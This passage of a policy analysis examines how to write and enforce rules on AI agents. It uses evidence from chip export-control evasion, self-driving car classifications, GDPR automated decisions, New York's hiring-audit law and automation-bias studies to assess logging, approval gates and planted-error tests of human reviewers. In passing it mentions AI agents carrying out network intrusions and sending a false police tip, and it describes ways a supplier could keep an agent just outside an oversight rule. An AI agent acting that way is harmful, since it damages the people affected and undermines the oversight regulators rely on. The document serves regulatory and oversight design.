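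Outsiders would still struggle to check the operator's account. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to protect their systems, and gave few details of each case. Protecting those systems is a good reason to keep this information from the public, but a regulator should receive it in confidence so that it can ask the affected organisations what happened.

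### Comparing evidence, cost and delay

| | Action-type rule | Autonomy-graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before harm | Permissions and lists of allowed systems | Code, settings and the points where the agent must wait |
| Evidence after harm | Logs matched with the affected party's records | Dated approvals and interviews with staff |
| Main gap | Nobody notices the effect, or knows that an agent caused it | Customers change the settings, or approve without reading |
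| Cost | Low for a short list of targets, high for searching every log for a forbidden effect | Low for checking the design, higher for checking use continuously |
| Delay | 81 days before the police heard of the false tip; about three months or more before Anthropic found the intrusions | Little for checking the design; for use, as long as the gap between inspections |

The autonomy-graded rule is easier to check before an agent starts work. Under the action-type rule, it is usually clearer whether the agent complied, once somebody has found the relevant event. A regulator with few staff might value the early check more, because it can inspect settings on a schedule but can't predict when an intrusion will be discovered.

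The work of detecting violations also falls on different people. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts because it held them and had an AI model to read them. The Philadelphia police could not have searched for an AI agent's tip, because they had no reason to suspect one existed. An action-type rule that relies on victims to complain therefore leaves much of the detection to people who are unlikely to find any violations.

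If a drafter can include only one measure, it should probably be a requirement to send a copy of the agent's log, in real time, to someone the operator does not control. The log should record permissions, changes of setting and approvals as well as actions, so that it can help check compliance with both kinds of rule. Whoever holds the maintenance firm's log would be storing passwords and business records from all the firm's customers, so the contract should also say who may open the log, and for what reason.

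## Preventing designs and routes that stay outside a listed limit

An inspector can check only the conduct that a rule covers, and a firm can often arrange its product or business so that the rule doesn't apply. The best-documented example is American export controls on AI chips. Since 2022, Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has sold China versions that it weakened to stay within the limits. Smugglers have shipped the stronger chips, and Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries.

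### The limits and the chips that fitted under them

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The new entry covered a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

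| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Outside | Outside |

As in entry 0D521, the rule joined its conditions with "and", so Nvidia had to change only one to stay outside the limit. It announced the A800 about a month after the rule and later the H800, both with slower links between chips but unchanged processing performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The limits therefore resisted evasion poorly, since redesigning the chips cost Nvidia and its customers far less than giving up the trade.

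The entry did cover chips "having or being programmable to have" the listed link speed, so Nvidia couldn't use the even cheaper method of shipping an ordinary A100 with the speed turned down in software.

The next version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

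Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, about 1% under the limit, with a density of 2.9. No limit applied to memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained AI models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about one million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, mostly chips weakened to fit under the limits.

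### From limits to negotiated licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, without first changing the published limits. In July it said it would grant the licences. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had cleared for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

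The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how officials review applications to export chips to China. They now decide case by case if the chip's total processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200, still face a presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries.

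Two further conditions make it harder to design a chip to fit under these new ceilings. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A special model for China would fail both. But a new design might also fail them even if it were less dangerous than the H200.

The American government also collects a quarter of the revenue from these sales, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November 2026.

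### Smuggling

The H20 was legal because it fell outside the published limits, and a government that objects to such a chip has to change the rule. The rule already covers the H100, so better wording does little to stop people from smuggling it. Smugglers respond to the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty.

Ending legal sales of the H800 may still have encouraged smuggling. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a congressional committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the new limits ended those sales. By early 2024, his industry sources described large operations smuggling H100s. Demand for AI chips was also rising quickly, so the timing doesn't prove that the rule caused the smuggling.

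Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. A paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 alone, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power.

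### What the prosecutions show

On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The departments also claimed that Commerce's monetary penalties had increased eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so the increase may come more from a few large settlements than from chip cases.

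A wilful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. But BIS had a budget of only about $191 million in fiscal 2024 to license and police every kind of dual-use export. Government training and outreach for exporters have slowed as penalties have risen, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. This could lead honest firms to commit more accidental violations, and it doesn't help find smugglers.

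Prosecutions are good evidence of how people smuggle and, if the charges are proven, of the minimum amount smuggled, but they are poor evidence of the total. Six investigations could mean that smuggling is rare, or that investigators have found only the careless smugglers. An increase in charges could come from more smuggling or from more agents looking for it.

Epoch AI combined indictments with investigative journalism and found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, less than half its median estimate. Customs data can also help, because they don't depend on anyone being caught. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent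 reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a $3.2 billion gap is large enough to need explaining.

Physical inspections can also mislead. Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, placed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of its chips also went to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the November statement announced no charges against it. The dates below come from the two departments, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* by Grunewald, Greenwood and Cameron, and *Recursive Self-Denial* by Rhodium Group.

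| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | Megaspeed reportedly imports at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore starts its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
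| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company on site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| 30 August 2025 | Huang leaves Megaspeed |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia audits Megaspeed at the US government's request and finds about 86,000 chips, but not the other 50,000 |
| By October 2026 | Nvidia says that visits to more warehouses have identified "substantially" all the chips |
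| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties |

At least 22 months passed between the start of the investigation and the Entity List decision. The departments explain that Justice took over the criminal case after the June 2025 check. Rhodium cites press reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS and then delayed the listing for months. Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences related to the declarations, though its other inquiries continue.

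The evidence about the chips is still unclear. The departments' statement gives no count from the on-site check. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also hasn't published how many chips it found in the additional warehouses.

If a complete count found every chip still in Southeast Asia, it would show that Megaspeed hadn't smuggled them, but Chinese companies would still have been using them all along. This use was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China.

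### Using a chip without importing it

A company in China can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it, so the chips never enter China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

BIS had accepted this kind of arrangement long before the chip controls. In an official opinion of January 2009, it concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. In other opinions, BIS found that no export occurred when foreigners used software on an American server without downloading it. These were reasonable readings of a law about shipments,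 but they left a way to defeat the purpose of the later chip controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows those opinions but does not fully reverse them. The licence requirement still applies to the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

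"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. To address attempts to stay below that figure, the rule counts "linked" data centres as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Linked data centres share resources and work over a network as a unified whole. An operator that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence before later giving Chinese companies access to that much computing power. Operators that have already given such access have 90 days to get a licence.

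The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies that have an American headquarters or parent.

An operator could still serve Chinese customers from several separate data centres with 700 H100s each. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is lawful, but chips in separate data centres are less useful for training one large model. Companies also have a reason to set up a parent elsewhere if the test is based on where they are headquartered. BIS tries to prevent this by requiring exporters and data centres to look for indirect ownership and control.

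### An agent built just below an autonomy limit

Suppose a law requires an outside audit of any agent that can make ten changes to a network without a person's approval. The maintenance firm's supplier could release an agent that stops after nine, avoiding the autonomy-graded rule in the same way the H20 avoided export limits. This would be lawful, unlike falsely labelling a ten-change agent as a nine-change one.

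If the supplier changes nothing else, the law has achieved part of its purpose. But the supplier could also count a script that alters a hundred machines as one "change," as Nvidia improved the H20's memory while staying under the limit on processing. The drafter should therefore also limit what a supplier would increase to compensate, in this case the number of machines the agent can alter between approvals. Exceeding either limit should trigger the audit. If the law required exceeding both, a supplier could avoid the audit by staying under just one, as chipmakers could under the 2022 export rule.

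Wording like that of the 2022 chip entry can help stop suppliers from using adjustable settings to stay outside the limit. If the law covers an agent "designed or configurable to" make ten unapproved changes, a supplier can't avoid the law by shipping the agent with the limit set to nine and letting customers raise it. An agent whose customers really can't raise the limit would stay outside the audit requirement, which gives suppliers a reason to build one.

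### A forbidden effect divided among steps or firms

A rule that restricts a type of action is more vulnerable when several parties divide the work. One firm's agent could map a waterworks' network from public information, a second firm's agent could write a script to stop the pumps, and a contractor could run it. A ban on using an AI agent to disrupt a water supply might not cover any of them, because the contractor, rather than an agent, caused the disruption.

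The 2023 limit on performance density and the 2026 clause on linked data centres both deal with similar problems by looking at the parts together. A drafter could adapt the idea:

*Steps by several agents, people or firms count as one operation if they share instructions, passwords or non-public data about the target, or if one person directs them. A firm that takes part is responsible for the whole operation if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, its purpose.*

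The first sentence relies mostly on facts that can be checked in logs. The second protects a firm that wrote a harmless-looking script for a customer who lied about it. American export law uses a similar test, under which "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't claim ignorance simply by not asking questions.

The clause also protects a limit on unapproved changes. Without it, a firm could stay under the limit by running ten agents that each make nine changes. A firm could evade the clause by keeping its agents fully separate, but agents that share nothing are much worse at coordinated tasks, so the firm would lose much of what it wanted. Like Osogami's proposal, the clause would still miss agents whose effects combine by chance.

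### A service run from another country

Either kind of rule can fail if it applies only to systems sold or installed in the country. The maintenance firm could send its customers' network data to an agent on a foreign server, and the agent could then make changes over the internet.

Drafters can fix this fairly easily in an action-type rule by applying the ban whenever the affected computer is in the country, no matter where the agent runs. Inspectors will be able to get the logs because the computer is in the country. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign suppliers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. Punishing a foreign supplier is harder, so the ban should also cover the local firm that hired it.

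An autonomy-graded rule has a bigger problem, because the code, settings and approval records may all be abroad. The most practical answer is to make the local customer responsible, by letting it use a foreign agent only if the supplier gives inspectors the records a domestic supplier would have to keep. The rule should treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one operator, and apply again whenever the agent's use changes, as the 2026 chip rule does. A small customer may have no power to demand those records, so the rule would push some firms towards domestic suppliers even when a foreign agent was safer.

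### An agent that nobody declared

A firm that secretly runs an agent with its approval step switched off is doing the equivalent of smuggling. An autonomy-graded rule already covers this, just as an action-type rule already covers a secret intrusion. New definitions therefore won't help much, and the regulator instead needs a better chance of finding the agent.

The copied serial numbers are a reason for inspectors to arrive without notice, choose which running agent to examine, and compare its activity with records held by someone else. Inspecting some firms at random would also let the regulator estimate how common violations are, something prosecutions can't do. If inspectors found 6 of 200 randomly chosen firms breaking the rule, the regulator could estimate that about 3% of all registered firms were, though the true figure might plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The estimate would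 still omit firms that never registered and violations that inspectors missed.

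## Preventing false or empty claims of human control

A firm can declare its agent openly and still avoid a rule based on the agent's degree of autonomy by claiming that a person is in control. The claim is false if nobody is watching the agent, and empty if someone oversees it in name only. Laws on self-driving cars, automated decisions and hiring software already depend on how much a person does, so they provide some evidence of how companies respond to such rules.

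### Cars: who assigns the level

Most vehicle regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and intervenes |
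| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Legal duties usually change between levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the person. Under the standard, the manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the feature to work, not on measurements of the car. Two cars could drive equally well on the same street and have different levels because only one manufacturer tells drivers to keep watching.

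Uber relied on a similar argument in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without California's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive a vehicle without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Uber argued that the definition didn't cover its cars because an employee had to monitor them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and a week later revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March.

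Uber's reading fit the definition's wording but would have defeated the law's purpose. Companies put an employee in a test car because the car isn't ready to drive alone, so almost no test would have needed a permit. The DMV won because it controlled the registrations and didn't have to wait for a court to interpret the definition. Drafters can avoid this dispute by covering any system being developed to work unsupervised, even if a person supervises it during tests.

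Tesla classifies its driving software as Level 2, and in late 2020 it told the California DMV that this included a feature for city streets. The classification kept the software outside the state's permit scheme. But from May 2021, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension.

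Tesla had already changed one name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, as the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has nevertheless sued to reverse the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February. Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that they need supervision (heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

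Customers have found it harder to sue as a group. A federal appeals court decertified a separate class action over Tesla's claims because there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

A company in Tesla's position has a reason to tell regulators that its product is supervised and customers that it is autonomous. Drafters can address this by treating advertising as evidence of the intended level of autonomy. If a supplier advertises an agent that "fixes your network while you sleep", it shouldn't be able to tell an inspector that an engineer approves every change.

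The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the model for Interface's liability scale for AI agents, gives the government rather than the manufacturer the final decision on whether a car counts as self-driving. To be authorised, the car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. Each authorisation names a company that is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

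In June 2025 the British government aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well officials make these decisions. The Act should stop manufacturers from overstating a car's autonomy. It does less to prevent understatement, because a manufacturer that never applies for authorisation can keep selling a very capable car as one that only assists the driver, and the driver remains responsible for the car's mistakes.

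### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction therefore depends on both the decision's degree of autonomy and its effect. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

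*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), made it much harder for an organisation to exploit the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score predicting whether a woman would repay debts, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

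The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The judges worried that under a narrower reading, SCHUFA could say it made no decision and so owed no explanation, while the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

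This moves attention from whether a person took part to how much difference that person made. An inspector can study that difference in a lender's records. If the lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the employee who signs the refusals probably isn't deciding much. But "strongly" isn't defined as a percentage, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that careful employees found the score accurate.

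The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more directly in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and it applied Article 22.

The EU had not amended the article by late October 2026. Governments agreed their position on a package of GDPR changes on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but four days later the European Parliament still had no position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The explanatory text of an earlier draft from May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026) would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would widen an exception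 and leave the courts to decide what "solely" means.

The UK's version of the GDPR goes further. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A purely formal approval therefore doesn't count, but somebody still has to decide what does.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

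The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. After two drafts and two public hearings, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule defining those words (DCWP, 2023). The rule covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment.

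The middle condition may cover a tool that has less influence on a decision and exclude one that has more. Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and splits the rest equally among four other criteria. The score outweighs each of them, so the tool is covered. A second employer gives the score and an interview 50% each. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the tool is probably not covered. Both employers may be using the same software, and an outsider can't see the weights.

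*Null Compliance* (2024) measured what employers did in the first months after enforcement began in July 2023. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. That autumn, 155 student investigators searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

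| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) still found only 44 public audit reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

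Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which probably explains many of the missing audits. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. But 26 replies are too few to estimate how often employers skip audits for this reason, and some of those employers may have had no tool to audit.

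Discretion is only part of the explanation. The published audits contained 386 "impact ratios", which compare how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group. Only nine were below 0.8, a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, but auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market fall below that level. They also said that some of their clients paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to publish it. Those employers had accepted that the law applied to them and appear to have broken it.

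The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 also found a problem with enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors repeated the check and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

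Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. Discretion over coverage therefore can't explain why the city missed so much. The auditors blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, although candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no authority to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it had the authority and rarely used it.

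Colorado now has to define a similar phrase, because its new AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to tools that "materially influence" a decision. Ogletree (2026), an employment law firm, reports that the state's attorney general has asked for views on the definition. Colorado could avoid the worst of New York's difficulty by requiring employers that use scoring software to file a short statement of what it does and why they consider it outside the law. An employer could lie in the statement, but an inspector would then have a written claim to disprove.

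### Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Even an honest claim of human control is worth little if the reviewer can't spot mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When its advice favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

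The participants were not professional recruiters. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was clearly wrong, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. That makes the result more worrying for a rule that requires approval of each decision. Someone approving decisions one at a time might likewise miss that an agent keeps giving one customer's repairs a lower priority.

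Professionals are also vulnerable to flawed AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors and gave the other half error-free advice. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

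Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

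Evidence from one real workplace is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Pennsylvania who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Some of the risk scores they saw were miscalculated because of a software fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

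One likely reason is that these workers had other information, including what the caller had told them. A radiologist also has the scan, but reading it takes fine judgement, which a confident suggestion can easily sway. The maintenance firm's engineer should therefore see the original fault reports and the current settings. If the engineer sees only the agent's summary, any mistake in the summary will carry over into the approval.

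### Remedies and how they fail

**A regulator can decide whether a system counts as supervised**, as under the British Act. This removes the incentive to choose a convenient label, but the regulator needs engineers who can test the product, and suppliers have to wait for a decision. The classification can be wrong if officials rely on the supplier's own evidence, or become wrong if customers later change the settings. This approach suits a few models of car much better than thousands of agents that each customer configures differently. For such agents, a regulator could publish the criteria, let suppliers classify their own products, and reclassify any that it finds mislabelled.

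An employee who approves 900 changes an hour spends four seconds on each. A minimum review time of 30 seconds would cap that employee at 120 an hour, so the firm would need eight people to handle the same number. The firm could reduce this expense by bundling many changes into one request. An employee can also wait 30 seconds without reading anything, so meeting the minimum doesn't prove that a review took place. Review times are more useful as a warning sign, because a four-second approval of a long script is strong evidence that nobody read it.

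Approval logs already show how often reviewers overrule the system, but this evidence is hard to interpret. If an agent makes one bad proposal in a hundred, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its proposals, which is more than the 93% approval rate for Claude Code. Requiring a set number of refusals would only encourage staff to reject harmless changes. Having a second engineer review a random sample without seeing the first engineer's decisions is more informative. If the second engineer rejects five changes in a hundred and the first rejected none of them, the inspector should ask why.

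Refusing a change also has to be easy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), and found that participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. An engineer who must write a report after every refusal, but not after an approval, has a similar reason to approve.

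**Tests with planted errors.** An inspector can insert bad proposals among the agent's real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer must catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors to pass, one who catches 90% of errors would pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. Of the remedies, this one most directly measures whether the reviewer can stop a mistake.

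The firm must build a way to block planted changes before they take effect, or a test could delete the accountant's backups. The tests also take up the engineers' time. Staff may learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the firm writes them itself, so the inspector should choose them from real failures and vary the timing.

The number of planted errors matters too. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test packed with errors would therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Spreading 20 errors across 2,000 real proposals will give the inspector a more realistic result but may take weeks. Even then, the test would miss the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues studied, in which each decision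 looks acceptable. To find that bias, the inspector has to compare outcomes across all the people or customers affected.

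## Updating the rule as technology changes

A limit of ten unapproved changes may suit the maintenance firm's agent this year but be far too strict or too lax in two years. Export officials have revised technical limits for decades, and those limits have aged in quite different ways.

### The missile regime's 500 kg and 300 km

The MTCR's strictest controls apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A US Defense Department working group chose these figures in June 1983, according to an account quoted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. The group wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest weapon a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group chose the range with the Korean peninsula in mind, the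 most compact likely theatre of war, where a missile based well behind the front would need about 300 km to reach useful targets.

Neither figure depended on how good missiles were in 1983, so better missiles did not make them obsolete. But more kinds of products came to meet them. In 1987, the Soviet-designed Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile above the limit. Large drones later exceeded it too, and the strong presumption against export applied to them, although most buyers wanted them for surveillance or conventional strikes.

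From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the rule for some drones. After revising the proposal several times, it acted alone in July 2020 and began treating selected drones that cannot exceed 800 km/h as less sensitive items, which removed the presumption of denial. BIS argued that such drones were widely used for surveillance and commercial work unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of the change also feared losing sales to foreign manufacturers.

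Critics worried about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the limits for drones could help justify relaxing them for missiles with conventional warheads. Some observers feared that buyers could turn drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents, though RAND reports played down the risk of conversion into missiles. The Congressional Research Service says the speed limit's effect on proliferation is unclear.

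The exception also seems to have led to fewer sales than its supporters wanted. The American MQ-9 drone flies well below 800 km/h, yet *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a 2025 Reuters report that a further change would unlock the sale of more than 100 of them to Saudi Arabia. CSIS blames the State Department's nonproliferation offices, which added delays and conditions when they carried out the 2020 policy.

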